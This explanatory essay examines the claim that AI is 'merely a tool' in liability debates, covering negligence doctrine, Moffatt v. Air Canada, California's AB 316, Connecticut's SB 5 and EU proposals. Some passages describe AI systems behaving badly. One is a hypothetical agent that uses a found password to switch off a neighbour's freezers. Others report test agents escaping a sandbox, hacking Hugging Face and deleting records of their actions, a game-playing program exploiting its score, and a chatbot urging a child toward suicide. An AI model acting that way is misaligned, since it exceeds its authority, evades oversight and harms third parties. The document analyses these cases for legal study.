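# The claim that AI is merely a tool in safety and liability debates

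## What it means to call AI a tool, and why the law cares

People who build, sell and regulate artificial intelligence often describe it as a tool, meaning that it is only an instrument of the people who make or use it. This "tool claim" matters most after an AI system has harmed someone and a court or legislature has to decide who pays. A tool cannot pay damages, so a person or company must. Calling the system a tool does not determine which one, and there are usually several candidates: the developer, which is the firm that builds the system; the deployer, the organisation that puts it to work; and the user, the person who operates it.

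Two American examples show that describing AI as a tool can support opposite views of who is responsible for harm. In *AB 316* (2025), its analysis of a liability bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that AI systems "are tools used by human beings" and concluded that developers and deployers must answer for the harm those systems cause. In *Demystifying AI in Hiring*, Workday said that its recruiting software makes no hiring decisions and that its customers "are always in control". Anyone who accepts that description will hold the employer responsible, not Workday, when the software treats an applicant unfairly.

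### Four claims in one sentence

"AI is a tool" can express at least four different claims, and speakers seldom say which one they mean. The committee and the company, for example, were not really disagreeing about what a tool is.

The no-personhood claim is that an AI system cannot itself hold duties or bear responsibility. Missouri's *HB 1769*, a 2026 House bill, would deny AI systems legal personhood in any form. The user-responsibility claim is that harm is the fault of whoever used the system, not whoever made it. A chatbot company makes this claim when it responds to a lawsuit by saying that the customer broke the terms of use. The neutrality claim is that the technology is neither good nor bad, so law should govern its uses and not its development. Someone who wants the police to pursue the fraudster but leave alone the firm that trained the model is relying on this claim. The control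 claim is that the system does what its operator intends, as when a salesman promises that a scheduling assistant will book only the meetings its owner wants. This last claim is a prediction about behaviour, so anybody can check it by watching the system run, but observation alone cannot settle the other three.

Accepting one of these claims does not commit anyone to the others. A ladder is not a legal person, yet if a rung snaps under a careful climber, the manufacturer may well have to pay. A dog is not a legal person either, but it does not reliably do what its owner wants. Nerve gas does roughly what its operator intends, yet most states have banned its production. The California committee accepted one claim and rejected another, holding that AI systems are not responsible actors but that they may do things nobody intended. Its analysis includes the story of a program that learned to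 play a boat-racing game by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this earned more points than winning the race.

In practice, though, people find one claim plausible because another is. The user-responsibility claim sounds fair mostly when the control claim is true, since a person who got exactly what she wanted from a machine is a good candidate for blame. If she lacked that control, the argument for blaming her needs other support.

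Legal scholars who use the word "tool" carefully still reach different conclusions about who is responsible. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) likens ordinary generative AI to a word processor, where the user directs the work and is responsible for it. *Acting with AI* (2026) treats the "pure tool" case as the one that product liability, which falls on makers and sellers, fits most cleanly. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) separates questions about an AI system's legal status from questions about whose conduct its acts count as. Denying AI personhood rules out one possible defendant but doesn't settle which of the others is liable.

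### Instruments, products, employees and agents

Judges do not ask whether something is a tool in general. They fit the facts to older categories, each with its own test.

Many injury claims begin with negligence, or liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the harm. A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected it beforehand. Causation has a factual part (whether the harm would have happened anyway) and a legal part (whether the link was close enough to justify liability). For the factual part, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) recommends a test that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome.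 A dozen people can pass that test for one accident, and the paper stresses that passing it does not make anyone liable. Where several people were at fault, the rule of comparative fault lets the court divide the loss in proportion to their fault, and any fault of the claimant's own reduces her award.

When harm comes through an instrument, the court examines how people behaved with it rather than the instrument itself. Powell notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, classes computer programs as mere instrumentalities of the person using them.

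Classifying an AI system as a product can expose its maker to strict liability. The claimant must then prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled in the United States. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), courts often hold that it does not, reasoning that software supplies only information and recommendations, so claimants must sue for negligence instead. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, covers software and AI systems, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law.

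An employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, no matter how careful the employer was. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Workers count as employees if the party hiring them controls how the work is done as well as its result.

An agent in law is a person or firm authorised to act for another, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires both sides to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Acts within the agent's authority then bind the principal. A program cannot agree to anything, so it cannot be an agent in this sense. The AI industry confusingly uses "AI agent" for something different, a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal.

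An invented case shows what depends on the category. A software firm develops a program that screens payments for fraud. A bank deploys it, and a clerk at the bank operates it and can overrule it. The program wrongly rejects a customer's payment, the clerk lets the rejection stand, and the customer loses 10,000. A court puts 50 per cent of the fault on the developer for skipping a test, 30 per cent on the bank for a badly chosen setting and 20 per cent on the clerk for not opening the file. (Many courts would refuse a negligence or product claim for a purely financial loss and leave the matter to contract. The example ignores this in order to follow one sum through every category.)

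| How the court treats the program | What the customer must prove | Who owes her the money |
|---|---|---|
| As an instrument | Carelessness by each defendant | Developer 5,000; bank 3,000; clerk 2,000 |
| As a product | A defect that caused the loss | Developer 10,000 |
| Like an employee of the bank | A rejection that would have been careless in a human clerk | Bank 10,000 |
| Like the bank's agent in law | That the bank owed her the payment service, and that the program rejected the payment within its authority | Bank 10,000 |

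The bank employs the clerk, so in the instrument row it is vicariously liable for her 2,000 and owes 5,000 in total. In the other rows, whoever pays the customer can often recover a contribution from the others. If that works, the developer and the bank each bear 5,000 whichever row the court chose. The category therefore changes the final split less than one might expect. It does change the customer's burden of proof, and which company bears the loss if another is bankrupt or shielded by a contract.

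Legislators can shift that second risk through joint and several liability, which allows a claimant to collect the full damages from any one of the responsible parties. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has proposed a model bill that would apply it to developers, distributors and deployers of AI. Each party's final share would depend on its contribution to the harm. The customer could then collect 10,000 from the bank and leave the bank to recover the developer's share.

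Applied literally, the user-responsibility claim would remove the developer's 5,000 liability and leave the bank and its clerk with the whole loss. Porter and colleagues warn that a person in the clerk's position, nearest to an automated system, can take the blame for failures she had little control over. If the customer had operated the program herself, making her both user and victim, and had borne the 20 per cent, her award would fall to 8,000.

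Now suppose that the developer tested the program properly, the bank chose a sensible setting and the clerk read the file. The program kept learning from new payments, and it rejected the customer's payment because of a pattern that none of the three could have anticipated. Because nobody was careless, the customer recovers nothing in negligence.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) named the situation in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for responsibility. He starts from the premise that it is just to hold someone responsible only if she had control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. An operator who runs the machine on those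 terms accepts responsibility for the consequences, but if the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an implicit manual, so someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible, while the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

No manual can fully describe a machine that changes its own rules while it works. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting and causing a large financial loss. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had altered its settings since installation, as designed. Even with a mathematical proof that average waiting times will approach the minimum, no one can predict what the elevator will do on a particular afternoon. Such a machine also has to make errors, because it learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes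 that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

The elevator is a dated and imperfect model for the typical chatbot, which does not retrain itself between customers. But Matthias also argued that nobody can open a neural network and read what it has stored; people can only infer its contents from tests. That difficulty applies to a chatbot whether or not it is still learning.

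The obvious reply is that people are responsible for choosing to deploy systems they cannot predict. A bank that knows its program will sometimes reject good payments for obscure reasons has foreseen the relevant risk. *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) denies that responsibility gaps exist. It argues that some harms are nobody's fault and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. It prefers to ask whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* makes a similar argument about negligence law, that a developer who calls a harm unforeseeable because the exact chain of events was new is putting responsibility in the wrong place.

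Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how specifically it is described. Suppose the developer knows that the program wrongly rejects one payment in 10,000, and the bank handles a million a month. Nobody can name the victims in advance, but about a hundred wrong rejections a month are predictable. Matthias anticipated this objection and dismissed it in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about elevators is no guarantee against error and so does not answer the question of responsibility. That seems right about blame for a particular error. It is much less convincing about compensation, which insurers routinely price from statistics. His paper mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but courts have long been willing to separate them, as vicarious liability shows.

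This reply also has a limit, because knowing the error rate does not make the bank careless. If the fraud the program stops far outweighs the trouble it causes, deploying it may be reasonable, and the customer still recovers nothing in negligence. Compensating her requires a rule that does not depend on fault. Strict product liability is the obvious candidate, but many American courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks, so foreseeability still matters. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, address a related problem. Much of the law depends on what a defendant intended, and AI systems have no intentions of the human kind, so their use might escape liability altogether. Ayres and Balkin want courts to apply objective standards of conduct instead.

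*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a harder case: treating a system as an instrument presupposes that somebody is using it, but an autonomous system may have no human operator. Pointing to the decision to deploy the system helps only if someone can trace who made that decision.

### Robots as tools

In September 2010, British researchers met at a retreat organised by two of the United Kingdom's public research councils and wrote five rules for robotics. The rules appeared online in 2011 and in a journal as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), *Principles of robotics*. Unlike Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which were instructions for robots, these rules were for the people who design, sell and use them, because the group considered robots "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools". The group wrote that humans are the responsible agents and that it should be possible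 to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars.

This is a very pure form of the no-personhood claim, and the paper does not infer the other claims from it. It rejects the user-responsibility claim outright, since designer and user might share the fault when a robot malfunctions. Its remark that knives can spread butter or stab people seems to endorse the neutrality claim, but it then proposes a limit on development, that no robots be designed mainly as weapons except for national security. The paper is less consistent about control. It calls robots tools for achieving goals that humans specify, but a few lines later it acknowledges that robots may learn and that users may get them to do things their designers did not foresee.

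In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped write the principles, explains why they call robots tools. Bryson describes a worry that people's fascination with robots would allow companies and governments to present the machines as the responsible party. Calling robots products was meant to stop manufacturers from escaping liability by claiming that robots are special. On this view, the maker of a robot should be exactly as responsible for making it work to specification as the maker of a car or a power tool. Bryson says the research council also feared that the public would reject robotics as it had rejected genetically modified food, and officials wanted to calm people down. By this account, however, the academics were the ones who insisted on the point about responsibility.

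The phrase about specification is the weak point. A power tool has a specification, but Matthias's central argument was that a learning machine's specification is incomplete. Bryson thought existing law should be adequate for ordinary commercial robots. It may be adequate for a robot whose brakes fail, but it is less obviously so for the payment program that did everything its developer designed it to do.

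Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, pointed out that if humans are responsible and robots are not, then every robot that takes over a person's job replaces a responsible agent with a non-responsible machine. When a human clerk at the bank carelessly rejects a payment, the customer can point to the carelessness and the bank must answer for it. When a program makes the same mistake, there may be no careless act to point to, so automating may free the bank from liability. Treating the program like an employee would restore that liability without requiring anyone to think the program is a person.

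Thaddeus Claggett, an Ohio legislator interviewed in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026), shares Bryson's motive. His bill would ban even limited legal status for AI, and he wants to keep people and companies from shifting their culpability onto it. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Kaste that "there is a hole in the law" where an AI system takes an action no one permitted. Both may be right, because a ban on personhood would keep people and companies from using the AI as an excuse, but there might still be no defendant who was at fault.

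*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) is the most direct recent defence of the tool claim. Margaryan, a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, was responding to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said that AI is an agent and not a tool because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan answers that an agent acts with forethought and intention, and regulates and reflects on its own conduct, which machines cannot currently do. In Margaryan's view, AI is therefore an advanced tool, rather than a competitor to humans or a collaborator, and "should remain firmly under human control".

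Margaryan's argument then moves from what AI is to what it should be, asking developers and governments to keep AI a tool. That is a reasonable request, but it would be unnecessary if AI were a tool by definition. A definition of agency, if one accepts it, shows that AI systems lack certain mental capacities. It does not show that they do what their operators intend, which was Harari's main concern, since a system could take power away from people without reflecting on itself. Whether developers and governments have kept AI a tool has to be settled by testing whether people control these systems, and early results for AI agents are not reassuring. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the people around such systems often assume the owner is responsible, but the systems do not reliably act as though they answer to that owner.

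## The defence that the AI acted on its own: Air Canada's chatbot and California's AB 316

A company whose software has harmed someone can also deny that the software was its tool, arguing that the program acted on its own and that the program, rather than the company, caused the harm. The usual example is a Canadian dispute over Air Canada plane tickets, although the airline may never have put its argument in quite that way.

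### The bereavement fare

The Civil Resolution Tribunal set out the facts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's support chatbot told Moffatt that Air Canada offered reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, and that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked the words "bereavement fares" to another page of the site, where the airline stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

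Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November. The airline refused to pay it. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. The legal question was negligent misrepresentation: whether the airline had failed to take reasonable care that what it told customers was accurate, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found for Moffatt on every element and ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The damages should apparently have been $670.88. Two sums in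 the decision are each wrong by ten dollars, both times at Moffatt's expense.)

Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. The phrase about a separate legal entity is therefore the tribunal's description of the argument, though later accounts often present it as the airline's own. In 2025, for example, California's Senate Judiciary Committee relied on a BBC article that attributed the words to the airline. The argument that Rivers reported is odder and has little to do with AI. Taken literally, it would free a company from liability for its human staff too, which is the opposite of vicarious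 liability.

Rivers replied with a version of the tool claim. The chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Rivers also rejected the airline's argument that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site, seeing no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. A German court reasoned similarly in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier reports in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves" and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

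*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on terms in its tariff without filing the relevant part, and it didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it ran. Rivers therefore had no evidence of how the airline had built or tested the system, and found a lack of care mainly because the answer was wrong and the airline had no good explanation. That reasoning was fair in this case, because the chatbot contradicted the airline's own web page and anyone at the airline could have compared the two. The decision doesn't settle whether a company is liable when it has tested its system properly and the system still does something nobody expected.

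### One sentence in California's Civil Code

Supporters of a California bill, AB 316, cited the Air Canada case as evidence that companies would try to blame their machines. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" the plaintiff blames on it. The governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

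The law covers many defendants. Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and it does not exempt small firms or firms that bought the software from someone else. The law would apply to the developer, the bank and the clerk alike in the earlier example of the program that screens payments for fraud.

Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The drafting is a little loose, because the statute lists causation and foreseeability under affirmative defences, which a defendant normally has to prove, whereas in negligence the plaintiff must prove causation. Legislators probably did not mean to shift that burden, because the Senate Judiciary Committee had written that plaintiffs would still have to establish every element of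 their claims.

The words "person or entity" also allow a chatbot company to raise the familiar defence that the customer misused the chatbot, even though it cannot plead that the chatbot acted on its own. AB 316 thus gives legal effect to the claim that AI is not a person and leaves the jury to decide whether the user is responsible.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described AB 316 as codifying what the Canadian tribunal had found obvious. In its analysis, the committee calls AI systems tools, denies that they are responsible actors, and says the only question in a lawsuit over harm from AI is "which humans (or corporations owned by humans) should be held responsible". This goes further than the bill, because it implies that someone must always be held liable. AB 316 only removes one defence, and by the committee's own account it leaves the basis for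 liability unchanged.

The committee also acknowledged that the defence it wanted to abolish was "theoretical", writing that it "does not appear to have been used in California" and would probably have failed anyway. A later staff analysis, the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), calls the bill "largely preemptive". AI companies facing lawsuits had instead argued that the First Amendment protects a system's output as speech, that Section 230 (the federal law shielding online services from liability for what others post) blocks the claim, or that the plaintiff had failed to prove negligence or a defect. AB 316 does not directly affect these arguments. Baker Botts considers the autonomy defence "always legally questionable" and thinks the statute makes explicit what courts would probably have decided.

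The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, gave a practical reason for legislating anyway. Its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), argued that rich companies would otherwise spend years litigating the point, and that uncertainty about liability had let social media companies neglect children's safety. Besides Air Canada, the letter cited Glimpse AI, whose chatbot had urged a user identified as a child to die by suicide. When a researcher complained, the company declined to moderate such conversations, saying that doing so would censor its "AI's language and thoughts". The company was answering a complaint, not defending itself in court, but it still invoked its product's independence to justify doing nothing. On the day of signing, the office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, also referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into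 self-harm or suicide.

The institute expected the law to reduce litigation by preventing motions and appeals and encouraging early settlements. Senate fiscal staff thought it might increase litigation, because removing a defence could encourage people to file suits they otherwise would not. Their estimate, reproduced in the Senate floor analysis, put the cost at about $10,500 for each eight-hour day in court. Both effects are plausible, but neither side offered figures for how many cases would depend on the defence. If the defence had really never been raised in California, the law should affect few cases either way.

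### What the industry objected to

Two technology trade groups, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill in spring 2025, when it did not yet list any defences that defendants could still raise. TechNet told the Assembly privacy committee that the bill would create something like strict liability by barring arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. Chamber of Progress thought it premature to specify what defendants may not argue while legislators were still debating when plaintiffs should be able to sue. It also predicted that the bill would lead to a flood of lawsuits against AI companies at every level of the industry, which would reduce investment.

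The committee answered that the bill did not impose strict liability, since plaintiffs would still have to prove the same things. It added that opponents had not explained why letting a defendant escape liability by blaming the tool would be good policy, and asked, "What recourse would injured plaintiffs have?"

TechNet's worry was about the wording of AB 316. The claim that an AI autonomously caused the harm could be a bad excuse, but it could also be part of an accurate description of an accident. A developer accused of carelessness may need to show that the system behaved in a way that no test had revealed, and a judge might have read the bill's original wording as excluding that evidence. In June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce narrowed their objection to this point. They told the Senate Judiciary Committee that they understood the bill's aim but feared courts would exclude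 evidence about an AI system that bore on causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The committee thought defendants could already present such evidence.

Legislators nevertheless added the list of preserved defences on 2 September, in much the same terms as the objection. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the amendments had removed the opposition. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records final votes of 38 to 0 in the Senate and 78 to 0 in the Assembly. The defences the industry had kept help explain why the votes were unanimous.

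### An agent that surprises everyone

Suppose a grocery wholesaler in Fresno uses an AI agent to lower its electricity bill. The wholesaler shares a power connection with the cold store next door, and both firms pay more when their joint demand passes a threshold. One night the agent finds the cold store's password in an old email, logs in to its control system and switches off the freezers, spoiling $80,000 worth of stock. Nobody at the wholesaler or the agent's developer had imagined this could happen, and the cold store sues both companies.

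Under AB 316, neither defendant may argue that the agent decided to do this by itself and therefore caused the loss, but both may argue that no careful company would have expected an agent with this task to break into a neighbour's freezers. The same computer logs and expert witness could support either argument.

They are still different arguments, because the permitted one is about what people knew and did. The cold store can answer it with the developer's test reports, or by showing that the wholesaler gave the agent access to its whole email archive without thinking about what it contained. This evidence wouldn't matter if the agent's independence were a complete defence.

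The rule on comparative fault also helps the cold store. A jury could assign part of the fault to the cold store for being careless with its password, and divide the rest between the developer and the wholesaler. It could not assign any fault to the agent, which has no money, so the defendants cannot reduce their own shares by blaming the agent.

But if the jury accepts that the harm was unforeseeable, the cold store recovers nothing in negligence, just as it would have before 2026, so the statute changes little for this kind of accident. In May 2025, the Assembly privacy committee warned that autonomous systems may strain the law of causation, which depends on foreseeability, and that some of their actions will be neither wanted by their owners nor traceable to a human design choice. It thought the bill "could be impactful in such cases". But foreseeability evidence is most useful to a defendant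 in those cases, and the September amendment expressly protects that evidence.

Even after the amendment, the California Assembly's analysis described the bill as foreclosing the argument that an AI system "acted unforeseeably". That is hard to reconcile with the final text. The best attempt relies on the idea of an intervening cause, an independent event that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. If the wholesaler had been careless with its email archive, it might still argue that the agent's decision to log in was an independent act, like that of a burglar who walks through an unlocked door. AB 316 seems to rule out this argument. That helps plaintiffs only modestly, because courts decide whether an intervening cause breaks the chain largely by considering whether it was foreseeable, and the wholesaler can still contest that.

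The analysis's own example is an easier case. A company skips recommended safety tests on navigation software for driverless cars, and a car meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates and hits a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the pedestrian wins by proving the design or testing flaws, whatever the software "decided". She would very likely have won without AB 316, because the company cut corners on a hazard every driver knows about.

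The bill's sponsor, the Children's Advocacy Institute, wrote that a negligent owner of a dangerous dog cannot shift the blame to the dog, and that AI should be no different. But California's rule for dogs is much stricter than AB 316. The owner of a dog that bites someone in a public place must pay even if the dog had never bitten anyone before and the owner had no reason to expect it. Under a comparable rule for AI agents, the cold store would not need to prove that anyone was careless.

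What counts as foreseeable also changes as accidents accumulate. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PBS reported that no one had told them to, and that some tried to delete records of what they had done. A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system after that will struggle to call this type of event unforeseeable, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Jorge Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

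Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argues that basic engineering practices would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that talk of autonomous models is a "convenient framing" that lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. If Khlaaf is right about the engineering, the case is ordinary negligence and the autonomy defence was never the main obstacle. The agents could still have been autonomous, since they chose steps that nobody had ordered, and a company can be careless by releasing a system that would do so.

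But better engineering may not eliminate the risk. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot prevent AI agents from harming third parties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a federal bill that would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Her bill would fill the gap that AB 316 leaves in the freezer case.

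AB 316 also leaves open the problem of intent that Ayres and Balkin raised. The Assembly privacy committee cited them when it asked how fraud claims, for example, would apply to harm from an AI system. Removing a defence does not help a plaintiff who cannot prove that any person had the necessary state of mind. AB 316 does not apply to criminal cases, where the problem is at least as great. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a prosecution over the OpenAI incident would succeed, because a conviction would require the company to have been at least reckless. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

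No reported court decision appears to have applied AB 316 yet, although trial court filings are hard to search and a lawyer may have cited it in one. Lawyers and researchers interviewed for *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees* (Newman, 2026) said that American practice had not yet settled who is liable when an agent goes rogue.

### Connecticut's rule for employers

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), also known as SB 5, amended the state's employment discrimination statute to bar a related defence. From 1 October 2026, an employer accused of discriminating in hiring, firing or pay can no longer use its reliance on automated decision technology as a defence. The bar applies only if the technology is a substantial factor in the decision, for example by producing a score or ranking that meaningfully alters the outcome. Spreadsheets and spellcheckers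 do not count unless they materially influence the decision.

Connecticut's rule is narrower in scope than California's but blocks more arguments. If an employer's software ranks older applicants last, AB 316 stops the employer in California from arguing that the software did this autonomously. In Connecticut, the employer also cannot defend itself by arguing that the software was an ordinary tool from a reputable vendor and that it used the tool in good faith. Whether the software had any autonomy is irrelevant there, so nobody has to argue about what autonomy means.

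Connecticut employers can benefit from testing their software for bias. The court, or the state commission that hears discrimination complaints, may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, including how good and how recent the tests were, what they found, and what the employer did about the results. This evidence could also hurt an employer that found its software disadvantaged older applicants and kept using it, leaving it worse off than if it had not tested. The sentence about automated technology appears only in the paragraph on employers, not in the separate paragraph on employment agencies, which may also screen candidates with software.

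Another part of the same act, which protects employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks, deals with much more independent systems. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model doing, without meaningful human oversight, something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The harm must exceed fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in property damage. Connecticut's legislators evidently thought an AI system might act with nobody directing it, but that section does not determine who would compensate the victims.

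### Laws against AI personhood

Other states have explicitly denied AI legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded the same kinds of thing from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI, land, bodies of water, plants or animals. The grouping of AI with animals and parts of nature suggests that legislators were mainly worried about nonhuman things acquiring rights, as campaigners had sought for rivers and apes. The newer Ohio bill, by contrast, is intended, according to its stated aim, to stop companies from shifting their culpability onto AI.

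Fears about liability and personhood overlap. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316 quoted a law review article by Michael Duffy, which warned that legal personality for AI might let the companies that profit from AI avoid paying for the harm. The worry had some basis, since the European Parliament had raised the possibility of such a status for robots in 2017.

But a defendant can blame something without claiming that it is a person. A storm is not a legal person, yet a warehouse owner may escape liability by showing that an extraordinary storm, not the owner's carelessness, destroyed a customer's goods. In a state that merely bans AI personhood, a company could try the same argument about its AI agent, saying that the agent's behaviour was an outside event that the company neither caused nor could have prevented. California's statute, which does not mention personhood, addresses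 the claim that the company did not cause the behaviour. The company can still argue that it could not have prevented it, and the plaintiff will have to respond with evidence about what the company knew and what precautions it took.

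## Electronic person or defective product: the European Union's consultations from 2017 to 2026

In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament suggested that some robots might need legal personhood. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on who pays when a robot causes harm. The EU decided instead to treat AI systems as products whose makers are liable for defects, and the Commission dropped a second proposed law that would have helped people harmed by careless use of AI.

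### The electronic person

Parliament accepted that existing law works when a victim can trace a robot's act to a particular person, such as its manufacturer or owner, who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. It thought the law would fail for robots that learn from experience and behave in ways nobody can foresee. Parliament wrote that the more autonomous a robot is, the harder it is to regard it as one of the "simple tools" of its maker, owner or user. Matthias had made the same argument about the learning elevator, and Parliament added a request for legislation.

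Parliament probably underestimated the EU's 1985 directive on product liability when it wrote that the directive could cover only manufacturing defects in robots. Under the directive, a product was defective if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and a badly designed robot can fail that test as easily as a badly assembled one.

The resolution listed six options for the Commission to study. Five concerned money: compulsory insurance, as for cars; a compensation fund; how to organise the fund; a register linking each robot to the fund; and limited liability for makers, programmers, owners and users who paid in. The sixth was to make at least the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in "the long run", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament added that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. In its recommendations on liability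 for the new law, it asked for insurance and a fund and did not mention electronic persons. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood*, Mady Delvaux, who drafted the report behind the resolution, wanted to start a discussion, not to present personhood as the best solution.

The electronic person nevertheless got most of the attention. Limited liability was arguably the bigger threat to victims, because it could have capped what a maker owed without treating the robot as a legal person.

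In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons. More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed it by April (Euronews, 2018), and 257 had by June (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). The signatories called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and Parliament's picture of robots "distorted by science fiction".

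The signatories also objected that a company's legal personality requires people to represent and direct it, as UP Magazine reported. This objection isn't decisive, because a robot's owner could presumably appoint a trustee. But the trustee would only be a person managing a fund, and it is hard to see what the robot's personhood would add.

Gizmodo Australia had a more practical worry, that electronic personality might protect the makers and owners of robots from liability, as corporate personality protects a company's owners and employees. Sanja Dogramadzi, a Bristol professor who signed the letter, went to the other extreme in TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), holding an AI's creators solely responsible for what it does. That seems too strong, because it would excuse a hospital that bought a surgical robot and never maintained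 it. The signatories still wanted the Commission to build an "actionable framework" for AI and robotics, rather than keep the status quo.

### Liability for whoever controls the risk

The Commission's independent advisers also rejected the electronic person, and gave a better argument. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) considers a driverless car that is itself liable for accidents. Somebody would have to insure the car or give it assets so that it could pay its victims. If the money runs out, the victims will try to sue whoever benefits from the car. If there is enough, the victims are no better off than under ordinary insurance, and the car's personhood is "a mere formality".

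The experts wrote that the more autonomous a system is, the less anyone controls the details of its operation. They therefore proposed basing liability on control over the risk of running the system, which a person can have without choosing each of its actions. They used the term "operator" for the person who controls that risk and benefits from running the system.

A system can have more than one operator. The experts called the owner of a driverless car its frontend operator because she decides when and where it goes. The firm that updates the car's maps and software is the backend operator, and it may well have more control over the danger. For machines that move in public places and could do serious harm, the experts wanted strict liability for whichever operator had more control. If a faulty sensor sent a transport robot out of a factory and into a passer-by, the factory would have to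 pay even if none of its staff had been careless. The experts did not think most smart home appliances needed such a rule.

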